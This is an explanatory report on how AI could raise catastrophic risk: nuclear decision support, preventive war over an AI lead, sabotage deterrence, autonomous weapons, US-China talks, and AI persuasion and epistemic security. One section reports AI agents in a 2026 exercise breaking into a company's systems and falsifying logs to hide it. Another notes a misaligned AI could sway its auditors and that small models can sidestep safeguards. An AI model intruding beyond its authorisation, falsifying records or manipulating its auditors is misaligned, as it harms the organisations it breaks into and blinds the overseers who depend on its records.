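All nine nuclear-armed states are modernising their nuclear forces, and SIPRI reported in a 2025 paper that they are also investing in military AI, partly to make decisions better and faster. In 2024 General Anthony Cotton, who then led US Strategic Command, said that AI would help leaders make nuclear decisions but must never make those decisions for them. The Pentagon tested five language models on military planning in 2023, according to a Bloomberg report that Rivera and colleagues cite. An officer involved said that the armed forces could deploy the technology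 very soon.

AI could influence a nuclear decision without being part of a nuclear system. If intelligence staff use a language model to summarise ordinary military news, its summaries may also reach a president during a nuclear crisis, without anyone having had to approve the model for nuclear use.

### What promises of human control leave out

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The following month, the United States adopted a defence act containing a statement of policy that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires positive human action. The statement is weaker than a ban on particular systems.

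Jensen and colleagues count seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, as having promised human control in some form. In June 2025, SIPRI said that just over half had done so explicitly. Some states may have made promises since then, or the two counts may be based on different standards.

The UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. According to the United Nations account, it demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI, which covers much more than the final decision to launch.

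General Assembly resolutions do not bind states as treaties do. The nuclear weapons states, which would have to change their systems, all voted against this resolution or abstained, according to Mennesson and Harjani (2026) in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*. The United States voted against it, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

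Governments also mean different things by human control. It can mean that a system can't act until a person approves (a human "in the loop") or that it acts unless a person stops it (a human "on the loop"). Su and colleagues found that states broadly agree on keeping humans involved in nuclear decisions but have not clearly defined which actions people must oversee.

Even the stricter arrangement allows machines to heavily influence a launch decision. Suppose software wrongly reports a launch, a language model describes the rival's recent exercise as preparation for war, and planning software offers three ways to retaliate. The president has six minutes to decide and picks one. A human has made the decision, as the promises require, but machines have supplied the false alarm, the explanation and the choices. Rivera and colleagues warn that people who come to rely on such advice may follow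 it with so little thought that the AI is effectively in charge. Autonomous weapons could also help start a conventional war that ends with a human decision to launch nuclear weapons.

Better rules would have to cover the steps before the decision. They could require confirmation from a sensor that does not depend on the same software, and give officers access to the original data and the authority to reject an alarm. They could also forbid planners from shortening decision time just because the analysis has become faster. A government could adopt such rules on its own and reduce the danger from its own mistakes. Reassuring a rival would be harder, because the rival would want to inspect software that is part of one of the most secret systems a state has.

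## How AI could make war between great powers more likely

False alarms and searches for hidden missiles matter most when two nuclear powers are already in a confrontation, but AI could also give them a reason to start one. AI might make great-power war, Ord's main example of a risk factor, more likely by shifting power between states faster than they can bargain over it. Autonomous weapons and break-ins by AI agents could add to the danger.

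### Why states fight when a bargain would be cheaper

War destroys things that both sides want, so some division of a disputed territory would usually leave both better off than fighting. States sometimes fail to agree on one because a government may misjudge its opponent's strength and offer too little. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) concentrates on another cause, which the political scientist James Fearon had identified in the 1990s. In a commitment problem, states fight because neither can credibly promise to keep a bargain once power shifts.

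Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state has a 50% chance of winning a war against its rival today, and that this will fall to 20% once the rival gains a lead in AI. The winner takes everything in dispute, and each side's losses from fighting equal 10% of what is in dispute. If the state attacks now, it can expect to gain 50% − 10% = 40%. If it waits, the rival can later expect 80% − 10% = 70% from a war and will not settle for less. That leaves the state with at most 30%, which is less than it can expect from attacking now.

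If the rival promised to leave the state 45% for ever and kept its promise, the state would get more than it could by attacking, and the rival would get 55% instead of the 40% it can expect from a war today. But both governments know that the rival will be able to take 70% once it is stronger. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, published by Political Violence at a Glance, explains that the rising state would like to give a guarantee and the declining state would like to accept it, but the declining state cannot rely on it.

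In this example, war pays when the shift in power exceeds the combined costs of fighting. The shift is 30 percentage points and the costs add up to 20. With other costs, the result changes:

| Cost of war to each side | Attacking now secures | Waiting secures at most | Does attacking pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45% | 25% | Yes |
| 10% | 40% | 30% | Yes |
| 15% | 35% | 35% | No difference |
| 30% | 20% | 50% | No |

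The example ignores concessions that the rival could make today. Suppose the dispute is over a yearly income, and the rival gives up all of it in the year before its lead arrives. The declining state then gets 100% in the first year and 30% in each later year, compared with 40% every year if it attacks. Attacking yields more in total after the seventh year, so a government that cared about the next few decades as much as the present would still attack. A slower shift is less dangerous because the rival has more years to make concessions. Powell's general condition therefore compares the shift in power within a single period with what the states would save by not fighting.

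The rival could also offer to slow its AI project or share the results. Powell found that the same mechanism can cause war when states bargain over something that affects their future strength, such as the Golan Heights in 1967. A state that hands over its best models strengthens the other side and may face larger demands the next year.

Outside inspection could make a promise to limit AI more believable. But Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), argue that military and civilian AI are too alike for ordinary arms control, because inspectors would have to look deep into a country's military and commercial secrets. Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies instead agree on standards, such as distinct hardware, that would make military systems recognisable.

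Powell also describes how war can start without a sudden shift. If deterring a rival year after year costs more than one attempt to eliminate the threat, a state may prefer to fight. An AI race that consumed a growing share of both countries' budgets could eventually have this effect.

### Who would attack whom

A state that is falling behind in the race to AGI might attack its rival to stop it from getting there, and a state that already has AGI might attack to preserve its monopoly. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, RAND, 2025) examines three scenarios for preventive war and concludes that its probability is low in absolute terms. It finds that a state would be relatively more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent another state's.

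A state that has the lead may also have a reason to attack. In an invented example, it has an 80% chance of winning now and expects this to fall to 50% once its rival catches up. Attacking secures 70%, and waiting at most 60%. The leading state already has the technology and knows that it works, whereas a state trying to prevent a monopoly has to act on a forecast. The leading state may also expect its AI to reduce its losses in the war.

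Burdette and Demelash assessed the likelihood of preventive war from a political perspective, assuming that rapid progress towards AGI continues. Their estimate of "low" is a reasoned judgement about a situation that has never occurred, so the probability could still be high enough to matter, given how destructive a great-power war would be.

### Deterrence by sabotage

A state that fears a rival's AI project could sabotage it without invading. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes basing deterrence on this threat. If any state made an aggressive bid for sole dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the attempt. Each state would know this and hold back. The paper calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

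*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how such sabotage could escalate. A state might begin by launching cyberattacks or secretly corrupting a rival's model, and in extreme cases destroy data centres or the factories that supply AI chips. The threat alone might persuade rivals to avoid provocative projects. States have often sabotaged each other's military technology, and the paper suggests that mutual threats of this kind may arise by default. If they work, they would also keep states from building dangerous systems, including misaligned ones, so they could lower the risk of an AI takeover while raising the risk of war.

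The comparison with nuclear deterrence has a weakness. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack that everyone can see. Under MAIM, a state has to act before its rival becomes dominant, so it must judge how close the rival is. The rival may be able to protect itself if the state waits too long, but a state that acts too soon will have attacked a country that was doing ordinary research.

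In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller of RAND notes that it would be obvious who launched a large missile strike, but it might not be obvious who was behind a cyberattack or an assassination. A government that cannot tell who sabotaged its data centre cannot convincingly threaten to punish the attacker. It could also mistake an accidental fire for sabotage and blame another country.

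States might try sabotage because it seems to risk only small losses. In the table, a much smaller shift in power makes an attack tempting when each side would lose 5% than when each would lose 15%. But the losses stay small only if the victim doesn't retaliate. If a government believed its rival was about to gain permanent superiority, it might respond with missiles to the destruction of its main AI project.

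Critics have proposed several ways to make such a war less likely. Miles Brundage, who reviewed Bostrom's book in 2015, would use force only as a last resort against states that had broken defined safety and security standards, after penalties such as tariffs or loss of access to advanced chips. Because the standards would be defined, states would know in advance what would provoke a response. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* rejects threats of preventive war and proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, RAND, 2026) proposes that the United States prepare to withstand a rival's AI advances, whoever is ahead. A state that expects to survive its rival's lead has less to gain from attacking, because the shift in power it fears is smaller.

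### Would leaders see a decisive lead in time?

These calculations all depend on what leaders believe. They would have to notice that a rival was about to gain a decisive lead, be confident enough to act, and act while they could still win.

In the invented example, suppose the declining state would keep 50% if the rival's lead never came. If its leaders think the lead is as likely as not, waiting is worth (0.5 × 30%) + (0.5 × 50%) = 40%, the same as attacking, so they would attack only if they were more than 50% sure the lead was coming. If war cost each side 14% instead of 10%, they would have to be almost 90% sure.

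Many leaders are probably much less sure about AI than this. For *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) interviewed senior national security figures. Retired Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan told them that decision-makers were torn between claims that AI would end the human race and claims that it couldn't add four-digit numbers. Another expert said, "We don't have an information gap, we have a visceral belief gap." Such leaders might miss a rival's real lead. That would make preventive war less likely, though it could leave them badly surprised.

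But leaders can also believe in a lead that doesn't exist. Mueller argues that stability depends on what decision-makers expect from the technology, regardless of what it can do. According to Import AI, a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, the RAND work on preventive attack creates a dilemma for people who advise governments. The race makes war more likely if leaders believe in powerful AI, so explaining the technology to them might increase the danger. Clark understands why most people would still want leaders to know, but thinks this objection to telling them deserves an answer.

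Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, suspects that the long period of uncertainty before AGI is more dangerous than AGI itself, because governments can easily misjudge each other's progress. She argues that a faster and more transparent race could be more stable. Transparency would help a government that wrongly feared a rival's lead, but it would also show a government that really was behind how much time it had left to attack.

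### Autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons can select and attack targets without a person approving each attack. They could make leaders more willing to use force, because fewer of their own soldiers would die. Experts interviewed by Pruet and colleagues warned that AI could make war politically easier and normalise "riskless warfare". In the table, if each side would lose 5% from a war instead of 10%, the shift in power needed to justify an attack falls from 20 points to 10.

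A war between great powers would still be dangerous for both sides even if robots did all the fighting, because each could strike the other's cities and trade would collapse. Autonomous weapons are more likely to reduce the risks of small uses of force, such as sending armed drones into disputed waters. These could become more frequent, and each one could escalate. However, a government that loses an uncrewed aircraft may find it easier not to retaliate, because no pilot has died.

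Autonomous weapons could also escalate a clash before people have time to intervene. Suppose two navies have autonomous patrol boats in the same strait, and each boat may fire if it detects an attack. One boat jams another's radar, the second boat's software treats the jamming as the start of an attack and fires, and nearby boats on both sides join in. If each system reacts within two seconds, there could be 30 actions in a minute, before any officer has understood the first. Several boats would already have sunk by the time national leaders asked their admirals who started the fight.

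An exchange like this would become a great-power war only if those leaders decided to continue it, perhaps because they misread it as a planned attack. Armed forces can reduce the risk by keeping autonomous systems apart and limiting what those systems may do without approval. But a commander who expects the enemy's systems to react within seconds will be reluctant to accept such limits.

Autonomous weapons might also favour defenders. Fearon notes that drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, but also helped Ukraine hold back Russia. He guesses that better targeting will mainly help the defender, because an attacker has to cross open ground to take territory. If he is right, a state that expects to lose its lead has less reason to think attacking now would work.

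### When an AI agent's break-in looks like an attack

An AI agent is a system that pursues a task over many steps, often with access to the internet. In 2026, some agents entered computer systems without authorisation. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Reuters reported that during a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

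If something similar happened to a Chinese ministry, its investigators might trace the intrusion to computers in the United States and find that the intruder had tried to cover its tracks, as a spy would. American officials could explain that a company's test had gone wrong, but they would probably say the same about a deliberate attack. Investigators could also mistake a deliberate attack for an accident, because once everyone knows that agents sometimes break into systems by accident, a government can claim that its own hacking was accidental too.

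The 2026 incidents are good evidence that unintended intrusions happen, but not that they cause wars. VOA's examples involved an American-based company and an American ally, neither of which had reason to suspect an attack by the United States. Hacking is common even between rivals, and governments have so far responded with protests, sanctions and hacking of their own. An intrusion would be more dangerous if it hit a system vital to a state's security, such as its nuclear command network, when that state already expected to be attacked.

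### The dialogue between the United States and China

In late September 2026, after a summit in Washington between Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the US and Chinese governments announced regular talks on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, while China's State Council called them the "AI Dialogue". In otherwise almost identical statements, both governments said they would exchange views on risks and benefits.

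In a speech on 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue was meant to protect both countries from shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. The Russian state outlet Sputnik, in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), quotes him as expecting the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement "firmly in command of this technology". He said the governments were still setting up the incident channel. According to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026), he expected Trump and Xi to take the dialogue further in Shenzhen later that month, at their third meeting of the year.

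The channel could help with accidental break-ins. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to systems in the other country would be a likely reason to use it. But each government would first have to require its companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be to warrant a warning. Triolo suggested that technical staff would have to run the system. Without these arrangements, an American official might learn about an intrusion from the Chinese victim.

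A warning is useful only if the other side believes it. Regular reports of minor accidents, which each side could check against its own records, might make a report of a serious one more credible. But companies and intelligence agencies would have reason to say as little as possible, because an honest report could reveal what a model can do or how the victim detected the accident. Triolo thought how long the channel lasted would depend on how well the two sides protected sensitive information.

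The channel does little about the commitment problem. Neither government has promised to limit its AI, and the strongest reason for a preventive attack is fear of what a rival might do with a future lead. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. He thought the limited results of the September summit might be close to the most the two countries could achieve. He also expected talks to help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence.

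Shared dangers may give great powers another reason to cooperate. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) modelled the AI race mathematically and found that risks that build up over time, such as misuse and misalignment, could create conditions for cooperation. A government that expects a careless race to harm its own country benefits from a slower one, even if its rival does too.

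### How fear of war could make AI less safe

If a government thinks that losing the AI race could mean losing a war, it has a reason to accept more danger from its own AI systems. Dafoe made a similar argument about close contests in general. Military rivalry makes losing worse, because a country could lose its independence as well as its market share.

Suppose thorough testing would lower a state's chance of finishing first from 50% to 40%, and its chance of losing control of its AI system from 3% to 1%. Testing would make the rival's victory ten percentage points more likely and loss of control two points less likely, so the state will skip the tests if it considers the rival's victory more than a fifth as bad as losing control. If the rival does the same, each state again has a 50% chance of finishing first, but a 3% chance of losing control instead of 1%.

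Brundage says that competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety and security, and that the consequences will grow as AI becomes more capable. Today the result might be a flawed product, but later it could be a catastrophic security failure. He expects competition between states to have the same effect, and regards the speed of the race as a danger in itself. Kreps, by contrast, hopes that a faster race would shorten the period of uncertainty. Their disagreement depends partly on whether rivals under such pressure would be open enough for a faster race to reduce uncertainty.

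Fear of a war between great powers is enough to make a takeover by misaligned AI more likely, even if no war breaks out. Better relations between these powers could lower the risk of both war and takeover, since a government that does not expect its rival to exploit a lead can take longer to test its AI systems.

### What holds great powers back

Fearon, whose classification of the causes of war Powell built on, doubts that AI will change the most important restraint, which is that a state able to destroy an attacker's cities is dangerous to invade, even for an enemy with far better weapons. North Korea's population is about 7% the size of the United States' and 2% the size of China's, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon concludes that even enormous economic growth from AI would not let a country conquer a nuclear-armed rival.

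He compares war between great powers before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, in which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the result. A confrontation between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more may outbid the side with the better army. In the invented example, nuclear weapons raise each side's losses from war far above 15% and limit how much an AI lead can change the outcome.

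This is the strongest reason to think that a deliberate preventive war is unlikely. It is less reassuring about smaller attacks, because a leader might expect a cyberattack on a data centre or a quick seizure of disputed territory to stay well below the nuclear level. Fearon accepts that AI-assisted targeting could help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan, and that nuclear war becomes more likely the more both sides care about what they are fighting over. The dispute over Taiwan would be dangerous even without AI, so AI is responsible only for any increase in the chance of war there.

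Armed forces may also be slow to turn better AI into military power. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's impact would depend mainly on how well armed forces absorbed it, and compared them to a person at a feast whose jaw is wired shut. Fearon points out that even a brilliant design for drone swarms would need factories, training and thousands of small decisions by people who disagree. If the shift in power takes decades, states have time to adapt and bargain.

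AI could shorten this delay by speeding up research. As an illustration rather than a forecast, Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times faster. Ten years later, navies would face technology they had not expected for a century. A slow shift also has a drawback, because it gives a frightened rival more time to attack while an attack could still succeed.

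Trade gives countries more to lose if they go to war with each other. HeadTopics reports that the United States and China have agreed to negotiate mutual tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction, and that China has promised to buy more American farm products. But heavy trade between the countries that fought the First World War did not prevent it. Bessent also said that the United States wants to "de-risk" its trade with China, which would make it less dependent on Chinese goods and so give it less to lose in a war.

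Finally, AI could give governments better intelligence. Kreps expects advanced AI to improve prediction and reduce misunderstandings, which would help prevent wars that start because one side underestimates the other. But better intelligence would not remove a commitment problem. Powell points out that growing certainty about Hitler's aims made Britain readier to fight as the 1930s went on. Accurate intelligence could similarly convince a government facing a rival's real AI lead that it had to attack soon, although it would calm a government that feared an imaginary one. Whether better intelligence prevents more wars than it causes depends on how many of the feared leads are real.

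## How AI could damage a society's judgement in a crisis

A government that correctly recognises a pandemic or an attack still needs people to believe its warnings and act on them. *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies* (Seger, Avin and colleagues, 2020) defines epistemic security as a society's ability to protect the processes by which it produces, distributes and assesses reliable information. In a pandemic, laboratories produce the information by identifying the virus, news organisations and officials distribute it, and citizens assess it when deciding whether to stay at home. A failure at any stage can ruin the response.

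Seger (2023), in *Should Epistemic Security Be a Priority GCR Cause Area?*, argued that people who work on global catastrophic risks (GCRs) should prioritise epistemic security. She thinks the level of epistemic security that a society needs to handle its crises is rising, so a society could fall below that level without its judgement getting any worse. She did not base her argument on the present situation being especially bad, or on threats to epistemic security getting much worse.

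Vaccination illustrates such a threshold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each infected person would infect three others if nobody were vaccinated, and that a vaccine blocks infection completely. If 70% of people take it, each case leads to 0.9 new cases and the outbreak shrinks. If false reports cut that share to 65%, each case leads to 1.05 new cases and the outbreak grows. The same five-point fall would matter much less from 90%, when the outbreak would still shrink, or from 40%, when it would have grown anyway. If each infected person would infect six others instead of three, the share who must be vaccinated to stop the outbreak growing would rise from 67% to 83%, even if the public's judgement were as good as before.

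There are four ways AI could make a society's judgement too poor to handle a crisis. It could persuade large numbers of people of something false, or fill the news with falsehoods that cost little to produce. People could doubt real evidence because they know convincing fakes exist. And many people could come to depend on a few AI systems that flatter them or all make the same mistakes. Researchers have studied persuasion far more carefully than the other three.

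### Persuasion in conversation

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults each talk to one of 19 language models. They instructed the model to argue for a given position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared the final ratings with those of a control group.

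Across versions of the experiment, the conversation moved opinion by an average of 9.4 points. Talking with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

The researchers also varied how the models argued. Models told to supply facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Models told to appeal to the participant's moral values did worse than those given only that basic instruction. Tailoring the argument to the individual, the technique many people fear most, added less than half a point on average. Training a model with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points.

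Another method was to generate at least 12 replies at each turn and have a second model choose the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about six points to nine, matching one version of GPT-4o. A group that wanted to spread propaganda could therefore use a small model this way to avoid the safeguards in the largest companies' models.

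Greater persuasiveness often came with lower accuracy. Fact-checking software rated 81% of all the models' claims as accurate, but for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share fell from 78% to 62% when the researchers told it to use facts. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of model and methods would move opinion by 15.9 points, with about 30% of its claims inaccurate. However, the false claims themselves may not have been what persuaded people, because one model became less accurate but no more persuasive when told to make up information. In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*, David Rand, a senior author of the study, said that a model starts making up claims when it runs out of accurate evidence.

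People may hold firmer opinions about presidential candidates than about policies. In a 2025 *Nature* study, Hause Lin and colleagues tested whether AI could change people's support for candidates. Before the 2024 US election, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the model's candidate rose by about two to three points out of 100, and roughly a third of the effect remained a month later. By comparison, political advertising changes vote choice by less than one percentage point, according to Vargiu and Nai's review of the results in the same journal (*AI chatbots can persuade voters*, 2025).

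The models had more influence on people who initially opposed the candidate they argued for. Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters* reports that conversations about policy moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris and potential Harris voters 2.3 points towards Trump. Similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland moved opponents by up to 10 points, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Studies show AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025). Rand said that roughly one in ten respondents in those two countries changed their answer when asked how they would vote that day. In the United States, however, the chatbots seldom changed how people planned to vote, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. The largest shift was among about 500 people in Massachusetts who discussed a local proposal to legalise psychedelic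 drugs, perhaps because few of them had thought much about it.

### AI against expert persuaders

People also persuade each other, so AI adds to the danger only if it is more persuasive than they are or can reach many more people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several kinds of human persuader, including debaters and canvassers, in four experiments with a total of 18,978 conversations. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues themselves, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations before.

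| Human persuaders | Number | Effect on opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have said in their place. The debaters used more facts afterwards but did not become significantly more persuasive. The AI lost its lead over them only when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a person. Normally it replied almost instantly with about 294 words, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write about 54. Limiting the AI cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12, so its advantage probably comes from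 the amount of information it can supply.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 or a canvasser. Compared with a control conversation on another subject, the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence.

These effects mostly faded. In September 2026 the researchers contacted participants again, and 2,782 from the opinion experiments gave new ratings five to ten months after their conversations. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

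The share of false claims in a conversation also had almost no relation to whether participants thought their partner had lied or made things up. In a pandemic, a hostile group could exploit this by running thousands of conversations at once about the supposed dangers of a vaccine, far more than doctors could answer. Hackenburg and colleagues also warn that a misaligned AI system could sway the people responsible for auditing it. In that case, persuasion would be a risk factor for an AI takeover.

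### Willing participants and whole societies

The experiments measure AI's effect on people who have already agreed to talk to it. Participants in Lin's experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). Participants in the British experiments were paid, and the conversations in the 2026 study lasted a median of 14 minutes. Few people outside a survey would spend that long arguing about policy with a chatbot run by a stranger.

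The effect on a whole society can be estimated by multiplying the effect on each person by the share of people reached. If a campaign persuaded 5% of a population to have a conversation like those in the 2026 experiments, average opinion would shift by 0.05 × 12.9, or about 0.6 points, and only about 0.1 points would remain after several months. This assumes that nobody passed the arguments on and nobody on the other side replied. Hackenburg and colleagues say that exposure can matter more than persuasiveness because it varies far more.

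Conversation may not always make AI more persuasive, either. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies on controversial issues in the United States, in which neither tailored nor interactive AI-written messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The British experiments were much larger and did find an advantage for conversation, but the different findings are a reason not to assume that the British results apply everywhere.

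In an emergency, the immediate effect of AI persuasion may matter more than whether it lasts for months. A person may have to decide within days whether to take a vaccine, or within minutes whether to leave a city. Frightened people may also ask a chatbot for advice on their own, which would remove the main obstacle to reaching them. But they would also be hearing from doctors, neighbours and broadcasters, whereas participants in an experiment hear from only one persuader.

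### Floods of cheap falsehood

Generative AI can produce false articles, pictures and recordings at almost no cost. *Misinformation reloaded?* (Simon, Altay and Mercier, 2023) argued that this would do less harm than people feared, because demand limits the influence of misinformation more than supply does. Someone who wants stories about a secret plot can already find more than they have time to read, so doubling the supply will not double the number they believe if their reading time and interests stay the same.

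Higher-quality misinformation may not be much more effective. According to *Fears about the impact of generative AI on misinformation are overblown*, the Oxford Internet Institute's summary of a paper, polish can work against a propagandist who wants to seem authentic, because a blurred phone video may be more believable than a flawless one. Targeted falsehoods also have little effect on most recipients, who ignore them.

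The elections of 2024 seemed to support this view. Up to 20,000 voters in New Hampshire received calls in which an AI imitation of Joe Biden's voice discouraged them from voting, according to Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic*. Yet the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, found no significant evidence that AI had altered election results. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, concluded that traditional sources of influence had mattered more than AI. Politicians' willingness to lie had a much greater effect, and campaigns found it as hard as ever to reach people who had so much else to read and watch.

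This is good evidence that AI did not cause the disaster some had predicted for 2024. It is weaker evidence about the future, since most of the models in the 2026 persuasion experiments did not exist in 2024. Election results would also not show some kinds of damage. AI could make the losing side less willing to believe the count without changing the winner, and that distrust could weaken the response to a later emergency.

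Demand for information also changes suddenly in a crisis. *Why Crisis Resilience Depends on Epistemic Security* (Seger, 2026) gives the example of Southport, England, where officials were slow to release details about an attack in 2024. Invented stories about the attacker's identity spread in the meantime and helped set off riots against Muslims and migrants. In 2019, rumours on WhatsApp led customers to withdraw money from Metro Bank, a British bank that was solvent. People who would normally ignore such stories wanted to know whether they were in danger, and they heard false answers before true ones.

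Seger does not attribute either event to generative AI, and ordinary users evidently supplied enough falsehoods to cause trouble. AI could make such situations worse by producing a detailed story with matching pictures within minutes, before officials have checked the facts. In September 2025, the think tank Demos and the Alan Turing Institute's security centre brought together 30 experts to develop scenarios of this kind, in workshops that Seger describes. In one scenario, a far-right group carries out a chemical attack, and deepfakes (realistic AI-made recordings) falsely blame a minority. Retaliatory violence follows, and people stop trusting the authorities. The scenario shows how one step could lead to the next, but the workshops did not establish how likely the steps are.

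If the deepfakes blamed a foreign government instead, the danger could spread across borders. The country's leaders might be fooled themselves, or they might know the recordings were false but face a public that demanded retaliation. In a pandemic, falsehoods can weaken the response even if no one believes a single large lie. *Tackling misinformation during crisis*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, says that false claims about cures, face coverings and the origins of Covid-19 made it harder to coordinate the response, a failure that would be more dangerous with a deadlier virus.

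### Doubt about true evidence

A society can also suffer when people stop believing things that are true. During the 2024 US campaign, a claim went viral that photographs of a large crowd at a Harris rally were fake, because her plane showed no reflection of the crowd. The Atlantic Council (2024) explained that the plane was angled away from the crowd and that thousands of people had attended. Some observers had warned of a "liar's dividend", the advantage public figures gain when they can dismiss genuine evidence against them as AI-made.

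Doubting real evidence can be reasonable when AI makes convincing fakes easy to produce. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a health agency hears of a deadly outbreak abroad and gives the report a 10% chance of being true. If it is true, there is a 90% chance that somebody will post a convincing hospital video. If it is false, there is a 1% chance that somebody will post a convincing fake. After seeing such a video, the agency should raise its estimate to 91%. But if AI makes fakes so easy that the 1% becomes 30%, the agency should raise its estimate only to 25%. Several videos would help little if one person could have made them all.

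The agency would then have to wait for better evidence. If cases doubled every three days, a nine-day wait would mean eight times as many cases. A government that wanted to hide an outbreak could exploit this uncertainty by calling every leaked video a fake. In a military crisis, a state might release a genuine recording to prove that its forces had not attacked, but its rival might reject the recording and prepare to retaliate for an attack that never happened. Forged data could also make military officers distrust a correct warning.

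A public campaign that only warns people about AI fakes might make them doubt accurate material without protecting them from false material. *Countering AI-Generated Misinformation With Pre-Emptive Source Discreditation and Debunking* reports two experiments with 1,223 participants in which a misleading AI-written article influenced people's reasoning, whether or not they believed that AI had written it. Warning participants beforehand reduced their general trust in AI-generated information but did not significantly reduce the article's influence. Correcting the article's content afterwards worked better, but only the warning and the correction together removed its influence completely.

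People who doubted the Harris photographs could check them against journalists' own pictures and the accounts of people in the crowd. When there are fewer witnesses, digital signatures that show where a recording came from could offer similar help. Seger includes such signatures among seven priorities for governments, along with stronger local news and agreed procedures for online platforms in emergencies. But a signature is useful only to people who trust whoever issued it, and a video filmed from a hospital window may not have one.

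### Relying on the same few systems

Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots each week, sometimes about politics (Hackenburg et al., 2026). Millions use chatbots to find information about elections (Hendrix, 2026, *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*). If a few systems supply most of the answers, an error in one of them can mislead a large part of the public at once.

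A society could judge a crisis less accurately if its advisers all relied on the same AI model. Suppose that five advisers each have an 80% chance of judging correctly whether a new virus spreads through the air. If their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 94% of the time. If all five instead repeat the answer of one AI model that is also right 80% of the time, the majority will be right only 80% of the time. A minister could still mistake their agreement for confirmation, and a leader could make the same mistake during a nuclear alarm.

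Using several models helps only if they make different mistakes. In Lin's experiments, models that supported right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those that supported left-leaning ones, and Vargiu and Nai report that the pattern held across countries and models. Switching to another company's chatbot may therefore not provide an independent opinion, although the models would not necessarily share errors about a virus. The companies could also deliberately influence many people by deciding which positions their models argue for.

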